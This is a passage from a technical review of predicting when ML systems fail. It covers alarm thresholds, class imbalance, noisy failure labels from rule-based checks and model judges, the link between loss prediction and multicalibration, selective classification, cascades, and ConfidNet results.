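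With a threshold of 2 percent, the company accepts up to 49 false alarms for each correct one. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to medicine in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, explaining that treating patients above a 10 percent risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

Suppose 100 of a system's 10,000 answers are wrong. An alarm catches 80 of the wrong answers but also goes off for 10 percent of the right ones, so an employee who checks every alarm makes 1,070 checks. Only about one in 13 of those checks finds an error. But if each check counts as 1 and each missed error as 50, the total loss is 2,070, compared with 5,000 for checking nothing and 10,000 for checking everything.

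The rule needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. If a predictor's estimates are all twice the true risk, its AUROC is unaffected, but the alarm goes off at a true risk of 1 percent instead of 2 percent.

### Too few errors to learn from

The base system's training data already have labels, but records made from them understate how often the system fails, because it was fitted to those labels. A classifier that Corbière and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, was wrong on 4.44 percent of its training images and 34.04 percent of other images. A predictor fitted to the training images would therefore have nearly eight times too few failures to learn from. Many of the recorded successes would also be images that the classifier got right only because it had trained on them.

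Corbière and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of recording errors on data held back from training. With a tenth of the data held back, their predictor got worse on five of six combinations of model and dataset. On handwritten digits with a simple network, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 57.3 to 33.4 percent. Only on CIFAR-100 did it rise, by 0.2 points. The digit classifiers were right more than 97 percent of the time, so a tenth of the data contained very few errors. Holding back more would have left less data for training the classifier. The graded target probably also made the training images more useful than yes-or-no labels would have, because the probability the classifier assigns to the true class varies even among correct answers.

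Rare failures also make the training data unbalanced. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) trained predictors for classifiers of ImageNet photographs. In one example, the classifier was wrong about 16 percent of the time. With the usual loss functions, the predictors called nearly every answer trustworthy, right or wrong. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the images and to correct answers outnumbering wrong ones, and they propose a loss that pushes correct and incorrect answers further apart.

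The threshold is probably part of the problem. With cross-entropy loss, Luo and colleagues counted an answer as untrustworthy only if its predicted risk was at least 50 percent. When one answer in six is wrong, even an accurate predictor may give few answers a risk that high. Luo and colleagues also fitted predictors to the ImageNet training set, which raises the problem of training data again.

Engineers often respond to imbalance by duplicating failures or discarding successes until the two are equally common. Suppose failures make up 1 percent of the records. Balancing them multiplies the odds of failure by 99, so a case with a true risk of 1 percent gets a predicted risk of 50 percent. An alarm set at a predicted risk of 2 percent would go off at a true risk of about 0.02 percent, which could mean almost every case. Dividing the predicted odds by 99 corrects this, but leaves little reason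 to balance the records.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on logistic regression models that estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. About 20 percent were. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but balancing greatly inflated the predicted risks. Without it, the ordinary model caught only 31 percent of cancers at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, raised that to about the level of the balanced models, which was around 70 percent. In simulations with 1 percent of cases positive, balancing never raised the median AUROC, and discarding negative cases often lowered it. This evidence covers logistic regression, and large neural networks may behave differently. But Elkan reached a similar conclusion for Bayesian and decision-tree methods: fit the model to the data as they are, and bring in the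 costs afterwards.

### How many runs, and how much certainty

Collecting a hundred failures takes about 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1 percent and about 100,000 at 0.1 percent. If each run lasts a minute, that is about a week of continuous operation in the first case and ten weeks in the second, not including time for labelling. New failures therefore take longer to collect as the base system improves.

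A small number of failures also makes the test of a predictor unreliable. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the sampling error of an AUROC. A hospital study, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, sets it out. For an AUROC of A, with n_1 failures and n_0 successes, the variance is

[A(1 − A) + (n_1 − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n_0 − 1)(Q_2 − A²)] / (n_1 n_0)

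where Q_1 = A / (2 − A) and Q_2 = 2A² / (1 + A). The standard error is the square root of the variance. For an AUROC of 0.80 it comes to:

| Failures | Successes | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 400 | 3,600 | 0.014 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

With 19 runs, a mediocre predictor and a nearly perfect one can get the same score. When there are only 100 failures, having eleven times as many successes makes almost no difference to the error in the score. Halving that error takes about 400 failures, or 400,000 runs at a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

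The first row is only rough. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the formula with a method that uses the full shape of the curve. Their results agreed closely on forty drug-screening tests, but differed most on the two tests with the fewest positive cases (8 and 16).

The share of failures an alarm catches at a fixed threshold has a simpler standard error. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives it as √[P(1 − P)/n], where P is the share caught and n is the number of failures. If an alarm catches 80 percent of failures, the standard error is 12 percentage points with 11 failures and 4 points with 100.

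Training on failures can help even when few have been recorded. In *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020), a trained error detector outperformed maximum class probability by the most when there were few recorded errors or the classifier was very accurate. Small samples make such differences hard to measure, though, and the experiments used ten random splits of each dataset.

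### Who decides what counts as a failure

Reference answers are a convenient way to label failures on questions with a known solution, but someone still has to decide what counts as a match. Liang and colleagues found that researchers studying uncertainty in language models sometimes require an exact match and sometimes only the same meaning, often without saying which, and then compare the results. Requiring an exact match would record "10 cents" as a failure if the reference answer is "$0.10".

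Engineers can check computer code by running tests, but a test may reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed in this widely used set of programming tasks. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, or at least 16 percent of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. Failure records come mostly from these often-failed tasks, so a predictor trained on those records would partly learn which tests are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of tasks in another set, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

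*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic labels with expert labels on 1,302 runs of web agents, language models that carry out tasks in a browser. The official rule-based checks passed only 55.9 percent of the successful runs, but 83.8 percent of the runs they passed were successful. The best model judge, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1 percent of the successful runs, but only 69.8 percent of the runs it passed were successful.

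These two sources spoil failure records in opposite ways. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs really succeed, and both sources perform as they did in that comparison:

| Label source | Runs labelled as failures | Real successes among them | Real failures labelled as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 800 | 132 | 32 |
| Model judge | 643 | 51 | 108 |

The rules put many successes in the failure records, while the judge leaves out more of the failures. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that its own model judge's success rates differed from human-measured rates by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules. But if a judge wrongly passes as many runs as it wrongly fails, its overall success rate will be correct even when many of its labels are wrong.

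Human labels are not perfect either. Lù and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 89.3 percent of the runs they both labelled. Some human labels are recorded while the system is operating, such as when a driver takes the wheel, and may reflect caution as much as failure.

### Automatic judges of robots

Robot researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which process images and text, to judge whether an attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The judges saw a recording or still images of each completed attempt, so they were labelling failures rather than predicting them.

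Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, but its score ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 depending on the source:

| Source | What it contains | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Mistakes staged by a human operator | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| PhAIL | Robot moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| BotFails | Staged mistakes in kitchen tasks | 0.67 | 0.75 |
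| RH20T | Human-operated robots, many tasks | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| REASSEMBLE | Human-operated assembly | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Some of this spread is chance, since the PhAIL sample has only 13 successes and the RoboFAC sample has only 60 attempts. But the low score on RH20T is based on 300 attempts. The ranking of the two judges also changes from source to source, so a team can't safely choose a judge by its average score. Google and others have since released stronger models, which may do better.

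Navasardyan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the visual evidence. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. When the images were ambiguous, the judges tended to assume success. In one case, the judge called the attempt a success when the grapes looked held from one camera but two others clearly showed them still on the table. Cropping the images to the decisive region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

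Other researchers had fine-tuned five of the judges to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they started from. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent on a test set in which 79.7 percent of attempts were failures. Given 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled 58 of the 60 attempts as failures.

Errors like these limit the score a failure predictor can be measured to have. Suppose failures and successes are equally common and a judge mislabels a random 23 percent of each, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Even a perfect failure predictor would then have a measured AUROC of 0.77, and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.66. Real judges make systematic errors, which are worse because a predictor trained on the labels can learn them. If the judge labels every failed insertion a success, the predictor learns to rate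 failed insertions as safe.

Staging failures produces more examples, with labels known in advance. A person can steer the robot into a mistake, edit a successful recording, or pair the recording with the wrong instruction. But Navasardyan and colleagues warn that these procedures can leave visible traces, which a detector may learn to recognise instead of the failure. Guardian, one of the specialised judges, scored 0.85 on edited recordings published by its own developers and 0.63 on average. Staged failures are not always easier to detect than natural ones. BotFails contains staged failures that are hard to detect, and 61 of the 67 natural failures in PhAIL were robots running out of time, which is easy to detect.

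### When an alarm hides the outcome

Once a predictor is in use, its alarms change the records. In *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied this for hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where a model predicts which servers are about to fail. After an alarm, Azure may move the running programs to another server or restart the machine. If no failure follows, nobody can tell whether the action prevented it or the alarm was false.

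Engineers retrain the model weekly or monthly because hardware and software change. If they record every alarm as a real failure, the next model trains on the false alarms and can repeat them. Li, Ma and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught. On Azure, the score fell from 78.2 to 57.5 percent over four weekly periods. In a related comparison that used the true outcomes for retraining, it fell from 77.9 to 72.0 percent, so changing conditions seem to explain less than half of the decline.

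Leaving out the intercepted cases does not solve the problem, because it removes the failures the model caught and keeps those it missed. In disk records from the storage company Backblaze, only 19 percent of the failure labels were still certain. By the last period, a model retrained on the certain labels caught 44 percent of failures, compared with 71 percent for one retrained on the true outcomes.

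Li, Ma and colleagues instead count each intercepted case as partly a failure and partly a success. The weights come from the precision of the first model. If 80 percent of its alarms were right in validation, an intercepted case contributes

0.8 × (loss if it failed) + 0.2 × (loss if it succeeded)

The table gives the average F1 score, in percent, over the last three periods:

| Retraining data | Alibaba disks | Backblaze disks | Azure servers |
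|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 49.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| Intercepted cases left out | 36.6 | 58.9 | 62.2 |
| Intercepted cases weighted | 45.3 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Weighting recovered most of the loss. However, it gives every alarm the same weight, whether failure was nearly certain or the case was borderline, and the first model's precision may change later. The true outcomes for Azure came from an A/B test, which compares groups that receive different treatment. A robot could similarly ignore a random share of alarms, but this is acceptable only where a failure does little harm.

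For the company with the language model, the gap is instead among answers that never set off an alarm. Every alarm produces a label, because checking an answer does not change whether it was right. The other answers stay unlabelled, so a confident, repeated error could go unrecorded indefinitely. Checking a random sample of them would fill the gap with a known amount of work.

### Records of a system that has changed

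Failure records describe one version of the base system. An update may fix some failures and introduce others. Retraining may also change what each position in a hidden state represents, so a probe fitted to the old network may give meaningless results on the new one. A predictor that uses only questions and answers can still run, but its old records may no longer describe where the new system fails.

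Such text-based predictors can stay fairly accurate when applied to new models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the records of eight models and then applied it to Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was not among the eight. The average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own confidence. They also found that language models predict their own correctness no better than other models of similar ability do. This helps explain why other models' records are useful, since much of what makes a question hard is the same for all of them.

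The predictor transferred less well to new kinds of questions. It still ranked answers on a new dataset better than a predictor trained on that dataset, but its probabilities needed adjusting. Records from 5 percent of the new dataset, around 700 answers, were enough for it to match the other predictor's accuracy and calibration.

This kind of adjustment matters even when an update doesn't change the ranking. If a new version of the base system halves the odds of failure in every case, the old predictor's risks are about twice as high as they should be, and the alarm goes off too often. Changing the constant b in the logistic regression corrects this, and estimating one number takes far fewer records than fitting a new predictor. But changing b moves every risk in the same direction, so a type of question that only the new version gets wrong keeps its old place in the ranking.

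## Theory: when recorded errors add to a model's own confidence

Suppose a classifier gives 90 percent confidence on each of 1,000 road images. It is right on 760 of the 800 day images and 140 of the 200 night images, or 900 in total. Its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. But the confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, because every image gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50.

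A failure predictor trained on records of these images, with the time of day as a feature, learns a separate risk for each group:

| | Images | Wrong answers | Risk implied by the confidence | Risk learned from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 40 | 10% | 5% |
| Night | 200 | 60 | 10% | 30% |

Night images make up 60 percent of failures, and day images make up 84 percent of successes. When a random failure is paired with a random success, the failure has the higher predicted risk in 51 percent of pairs and the same risk in another 43 percent. With ties counted as half, the AUROC rises to 0.72. The average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right) falls from 0.090 to 0.080.

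The recorded errors helped because the model's confidence was too low by day and too high at night, and the failure predictor had a feature that distinguished the two. With only the confidence as input, the predictor would have learned from the same records that 10 percent of answers are wrong, which the confidence already implied.

### Predicting a model's loss

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. In its setting, a model outputs a probability p that a label y is 1 rather than 0. A loss function ℓ(y, p) measures how bad that output is given the label, and the task is to estimate the loss before the label is known. Failure prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

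The model already supplies an estimate of its own. If its probabilities were correct, its expected loss would be

H(p) = p × ℓ(1, p) + (1 − p) × ℓ(0, p)

For the squared loss (y − p)², this self-estimate is p(1 − p). For a simple count of wrong answers, it is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The advantage of a trained loss predictor LP is the amount by which it reduces the squared error of the self-estimate:

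adv(LP) = E[(ℓ − H(p))²] − E[(ℓ − LP)²]

E is the average over all the cases the model may meet. In the road example, the advantage is 0.090 − 0.080 = 0.010.

A loss predictor may receive p alone, p and the input, or p, the input and a further representation of the input. A probe uses the base system's hidden state, which is an internal representation. A sufficiently powerful loss predictor could recompute that state from the input, so the hidden state saves computation without adding information. An external representation can add information. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays but also knows each patient's medical history.

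Their theorem links the advantage to a stricter form of calibration. Ordinary calibration requires p to be right on average among all cases with the same p, which the road classifier achieves. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) warns that this can't be a standalone test of a good predictor. Multicalibration requires p to be right on average within many subgroups too, and the subgroups may overlap. Each subgroup becomes a weight function c with values between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest discrepancy over a chosen collection of them:

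MCE = max_c |E[(y − p) × c]|

Let y = 1 when the road classifier's answer is right. If c is 1 at night and 0 by day, the average is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.04. The multicalibration error is then at least 0.04 for any collection that includes this c.

### The theorem and its proof

For any collection of loss predictors, Gollakota and colleagues prove that

½ × (largest advantage) ≤ MCE ≤ √(largest advantage after blending)

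The left side means that if a loss predictor has an advantage of α, the multicalibration error (MCE) is at least α/2. The right side means that an MCE of β lets us build a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². "Blending" expands the collection of loss predictors by adding mixtures of each one with the self-estimate. The weight functions in this MCE come from the places where a loss predictor and the self-estimate differ.

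The proof starts from an identity. It holds for every proper loss, which is a loss whose expected value is lowest when p is the true probability:

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) × H′(p), where H′(p) = ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p)

The self-estimate is therefore off by (y − p) × H′(p) in each case, which is the model's error in predicting the label multiplied by a factor that depends only on p.

Now let δ be the amount by which a loss predictor changes the self-estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition of the advantage gives

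adv = 2 × E[δ × (y − p) × H′(p)] − E[δ²]

The last term can only reduce the advantage, so an advantage of α requires the first average to be at least α/2. The model is then miscalibrated with respect to the weight function δ × H′(p).

Conversely, if that average is β for some δ between −1 and 1, adding β × δ to the self-estimate gives an advantage of 2β² − β² × E[δ²], which is at least β². If the new estimate falls outside 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end can only reduce the error.

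Both directions of the proof hold for the road images. The failure predictor lowers the estimated risk by 0.05 for daytime images and raises it by 0.20 for night images. The average in the proof is 0.010, above the required 0.005. For the other direction, setting δ to −1 by day and +1 at night gives β = 0.08. The new risks are 2 percent by day and 18 percent at night, and the squared error falls by 0.0064, which is exactly β². Because the guarantee depends on the square of β, a slight miscalibration may give a very small advantage.

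The correspondence fails where H′(p) is zero. A model that always outputs 1/2 has a squared loss of 1/4 whatever the label, so its estimate of its own loss is perfect even if its probabilities are badly wrong. This problem doesn't arise when the loss counts wrong answers, because that loss always depends on the label.

### How large the advantage is in practice

Gollakota and colleagues tested the correspondence on two tabular datasets, one of credit card defaults and one of bank marketing. They trained six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor, which received both the input and p. They measured calibration error within subgroups defined by features such as education and occupation, using 13 subgroups in one dataset and 15 in the other. The loss predictors' advantage was larger for base models with a higher calibration error in their worst subgroup.

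For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the loss predictor's advantage was also largest in the worst-calibrated subgroups. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated, and the loss predictor had a negligible advantage on them even within subgroups. So failure records can add almost nothing for a well-trained model if the failure predictor has no extra information. But these models were small, and none of the loss predictors used hidden states.

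*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) reports a pattern like that of the day and night images in VGGT, a large vision model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs and gives a confidence with its output. Across a benchmark of difficult image pairs, VGGT fails more often when its confidence is low, with a failure rate of 64 percent in the least confident quarter. But within each quarter, confidence predicts failure barely better than chance, while a probe trained on the model's internal features can still predict it. The probe therefore adds the most information among cases with similar confidence.

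### Repairing the confidence with the same records

Anyone who finds such a pattern can use it to correct the model's confidence. Changing the confidence to 95 percent by day and 70 percent at night gives the road classifier the same AUROC, 0.72, as a failure predictor that uses only the time of day, so the predictor no longer has an advantage. Gollakota and colleagues likewise conclude that when a network is trained with a second output that predicts the loss, by the end of training either the second output adds little to the self-estimate or the first output could still be improved.

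A repair can also prevent errors. If a two-class classifier is right on only 40 percent of some group, the corrected probability favours the other class, and switching raises accuracy in that group to 60 percent. A separate failure predictor would only flag likely errors. Such a predictor is still useful when the base system can't be changed, or when the system's user has information that its developer lacked.

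The theorem also assumes that the model has a self-estimate to compare against. Gollakota and colleagues note that models for tasks such as marking out objects in an image may not have one. A robot policy that outputs movements without a probability that the task will succeed may also lack one. Failure records may therefore add more for robots than for classifiers, though the theorem does not prove this.

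Tax, Haimovich and colleagues describe repairs of this kind at Meta in *MCGrad* (2025). Their method trains decision trees on the input features and the model's current prediction, uses them to correct that prediction, and repeats the process on the corrected version until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Nobody has to name the subgroups in advance. In live tests, 24 of 27 models did significantly better with MCGrad than with Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits a single S-shaped curve to the model's score, so it could not separate day from night.

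On a second platform, MCGrad improved the AUROC of 80.2 percent of 120 models. This AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive and negative cases in its original task, so it is only indirect evidence about error prediction. The median calibration error fell by 54 percent, while the median AUROC rose by only 0.17 percent, although a tenth of the models gained 3 percent or more in AUROC. Most of these production models apparently needed their probabilities corrected but already ranked cases nearly as well as their features allowed.

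### The gap to a perfect ranking

A lower squared error doesn't always mean better warnings. If the road classifier gave a confidence of 99 percent on every image but was right on only 90 percent of them, correcting the confidence to 90 percent would reduce the squared error by 0.0081 and leave the AUROC at 0.50.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, examine ranking directly. A selective classifier withholds its least confident answers, and its coverage c is the share of cases it answers. If its accuracy on all cases is a, a perfect ranking would accept every right answer before any wrong one. The accuracy on accepted cases would then be

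1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The selective-classification gap is the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy. At 80 percent coverage, the ideal for the road classifier is 100 percent. Because its confidence is constant, images are in effect chosen at random, so the actual accuracy is 90 percent and the gap is 10 points. The failure predictor accepts the day images, which cuts the gap to 5 points.

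Rabanser and Papernot show that five sources of error together limit the gap. Noise in the labels makes some cases unpredictable for any model. A classifier that is too simple makes avoidable mistakes. Ranking error arises when the wrong cases are accepted:

ranking error = (average chance of being right among the best c of cases) − (the same average among the accepted cases)

The other two are sampling noise from a finite test set and a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift. If the time of day is the only clue to the road classifier's errors, the constant confidence has a ranking error of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the failure predictor has none. The remaining 5 points are noise, which more failure records cannot remove.

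Noise can account for much of the gap. For Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, the gap on a multiple-choice test, averaged over all coverages, was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Rabanser and Papernot sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also include questions that are hard rather than noisy.

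Rescaling the confidence, for example by Platt scaling, can't reduce the ranking error if the cases stay in the same order, because the classifier still accepts the same 80 percent of them.

Temperature scaling, the most common correction for neural networks, is a partial exception. It divides the scores that go into the softmax by a constant T. With three or more classes, this can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. In one constructed example, the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1 but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Such swaps are rare. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks but left their gaps almost unchanged.

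Closing the ranking part of the gap requires new information about individual cases, but that information doesn't have to come from failure records. In the same experiments, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Rabanser and Papernot also trained loss predictors on a network's hidden states. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car photographs, the predictors' advantage over the softmax confidence grew substantially as the base network trained, but their advantage over an ensemble's confidence hardly changed. An ensemble may therefore capture some of the information in failure records. However, the published curves show only the change since the first round of training, not how much advantage remained at the end.

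Rabanser and Papernot also claim that the ranking error is never more than √(2 × largest advantage). This formula is too optimistic when coverage is low, because the proof omits a division by the coverage, c. Suppose a tenth of cases are always right, the rest are right 80 percent of the time, and the model's confidence is 0.82 for every case. Accepting only the best tenth would raise accuracy by 0.18, but the formula gives a maximum of 0.085. The general link between loss prediction and ranking still holds, but the guarantee is weaker for systems that answer few cases.

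### When confidence is enough to hand a case over

Even a perfect ranking of risks may be the wrong guide to action. In a cascade, a small model answers first and passes some cases to a larger one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for doing this. Let q_1 and q_2 be the chances that the first and second models are right about a case, and let k be the cost of using the second:

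pass the case on if q_2 − q_1 > k

A rule based on the first model's confidence uses only q_1. It does just as well as a rule based on q_1 − q_2 if both put the cases in the same order. This always happens when the second model is equally reliable on every case, like the employee who was assumed to catch every wrong answer to a customer.

Suppose instead that the road classifier can send images to a larger model that is right on 99 percent of day images and 70 percent of night images. Sending it a day image raises the chance of a right answer by 4 points, while sending it a night image gains nothing. A failure predictor that gave the road classifier's exact risk of error on each image would still send the night images first. Choosing well which images to send requires records of both models' results.

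Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence should do badly. In the first, the second model was a specialist in dogs, trained on every dog photograph in ImageNet but only a small share of the other photographs. In the second, some classes had random training labels, so the larger model was no better on them than the smaller one. In the third, both models were trained on data in which some classes were rare, then tested on data in which all classes were equally common.

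The experiments compared the first model's confidence with small networks as ways to decide which cases to pass to the second model. The networks received all the class probabilities from the first model, and one was trained to predict whether the second model would be right where the first was wrong. For the same number of cases passed on, the learned rules gave higher accuracy than confidence when the second model was specialised, when there was noise, and when there was shift. The benefit grew as any of these increased. When the second model was a good generalist, confidence was about as good.

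A learned rule adds little in two cases. If the second model's probabilities are exactly right, the first model is already trained to estimate the same quantities, and a rule that uses only the first model's output is unlikely to estimate them better. If the second model's errors are unpredictable, the best available estimate of q_2 is a constant, and the rule reduces to confidence. Learning can also do harm, as when the dog specialist had trained on 8 percent of the other photographs. Its errors were then harder to predict, and one learned rule fitted its training data but failed on the test.

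These experiments all used image classifiers. *EpiArb* (2026) cites later findings that stronger models do no better than weaker ones on some items in machine translation and in grading answers against a rubric, so the problem extends beyond images.

### What correct examples cannot settle

The results so far compare failure records with a model's own confidence. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) compares failure records with correct examples alone. It treats the truth as an unknown set of statements, drawn from a known list of possible sets. A detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

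For most lists of possible sets of true statements, a detector that receives only true statements cannot determine whether a model produces false ones. Suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the model produces every whole number. After any number of examples, a number that has not appeared could be false, or it could be true and still to come. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable list, because it can report a problem once it receives one that the model can produce.

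This supports collecting failures in principle, but it has little bearing on failure predictors. The detector judges the model as a whole, and its labelled examples eventually include every possible statement, so it only has to look up labels. A failure predictor must judge cases that nobody has labelled. The impossibility result also leaves out other signals, such as the model's uncertainty.

### One distribution

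In Gollakota and colleagues' theorem, the advantage and the multicalibration error are defined by averages over the same distribution of cases, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a failure predictor used on cases from a different distribution. Even when the distribution is the same, a predictor fitted to few records may fail to achieve the advantage because of sampling error.

Learned risks remain correct under some shifts in the data. If half the road images are taken at night instead of a fifth, and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 82.5 percent. The constant confidence of 90 percent is then too high, but the learned risks of 5 percent by day and 30 percent at night are still correct.

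Other shifts make a failure predictor trained on recorded errors less accurate than the model's own confidence. If a new camera lowers accuracy on day images to 60 percent, the failure predictor still rates night images as riskier, although they are now the safer group. With the original mix of images, its AUROC drops to 0.47, below the 0.50 of the constant confidence. Tax and colleagues found a related problem when they examined a sample of the Meta models that MCGrad had made worse. Most of the cases came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations.

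## Tests on held-out data of the same kind

Failure records should help most when new cases resemble the recorded ones, as they do in most tests of failure predictors. Researchers collect a base system's answers from one source, label them, fit the predictor on some and test it on the rest. The test data therefore has no distribution shift that could reverse the learned risks, as the new camera did in the road example. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether recorded failures improve on an uncertainty score, but their conditions favour the failure predictor.

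### Image classifiers: ConfidNet

In 2019, Corbière and colleagues attached a network called ConfidNet to image classifiers to estimate the probability they gave to the true class. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph of a cat 0.7 for cat, and another 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for cat. The top probability is 0.7 both times, but the probability of the true class is 0.7 for the right answer and 0.2 for the wrong one. Entropy has the same weakness as the top probability, because a 0.65/0.35 split between two classes has the same entropy whichever class is correct.

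On CIFAR-10, the true-class probabilities of right and wrong answers barely overlapped, but ConfidNet can only estimate those probabilities. If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, the expected probability of the true class would be the sum of the squares of all the class probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.54. Computing this requires no failure records, so training on recorded failures can help only where the classifier's probabilities are wrong in a recognisable way, as the multicalibration theorem also implies.

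Corbière and colleagues first trained the new layers while keeping the classifier fixed. They then copied the classifier's earlier layers and adjusted the copy for error prediction. This second step added one or two percentage points to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for errors.

They compared ConfidNet with the top softmax probability, Monte Carlo dropout and Trust Score. Trust Score divides an input's distance from the nearest training examples outside the predicted class by its distance from the nearest ones in that class. It uses the training labels but no recorded errors. ConfidNet had the highest AUROC on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CamVid, a set of road scenes in which the base system labels every pixel.

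Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the image-classification tests and averaged five runs. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the error rate, so the values are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset and classifier | AUROC: softmax | Dropout | ConfidNet | AUPR: softmax | Dropout | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.973 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.473 | 0.410 | 0.597 |
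| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.361 | 0.421 | 0.455 |
| SVHN | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.462 | 0.452 | 0.486 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.921 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.537 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.713 | 0.719 | 0.736 |

The AUROC gains over softmax are between 0.002 and 0.013. On SVHN the gain is hardly larger than the variation between runs. AUPR improves much more on the digits, where errors are rare. When errors are rare, a few correct answers near the top of the risk ranking can make up a large share of the alarms while hardly changing the AUROC.

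Repeating the runs also reduced the largest gain reported in 2019. For the simple MNIST network, the original AUPR was 0.377 with softmax and 0.574 with ConfidNet, a difference of 0.197. In the five-run averages the difference was 0.125, mainly because softmax did better. On CIFAR-100, the error rate among retained answers, averaged over all thresholds, was 10.1 percent with dropout and 10.8 percent with ConfidNet. But dropout also changes the classifier's answers, so its lower error rate may not come from better warnings.

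The main comparisons do not include deep ensembles, which did best in Weiss and Tonella's experiments and in Rabanser and Papernot's, so these results can't show that training on recorded errors predicts failures better than the best uncertainty estimate.

Later results are mixed. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) combines ConfidNet's target with a classifier that learns a distribution over class probabilities and reports better failure prediction on images. But Jaeger and colleagues found that the plain softmax score performed best overall in a broader comparison that included ConfidNet. Their tests included shifted data, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the results in the table.

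### Classifiers with inaccessible internals: Risk Advisor

ConfidNet needs the classifier's hidden state. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, designed a predictor called Risk Advisor that needs only the classifier's training data and its predictions on them. Ten models, each made of many small decision trees, learn to predict from the input whether the classifier is wrong. Their average is the predicted chance of error p, and the final score is

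risk score = p + H(p)

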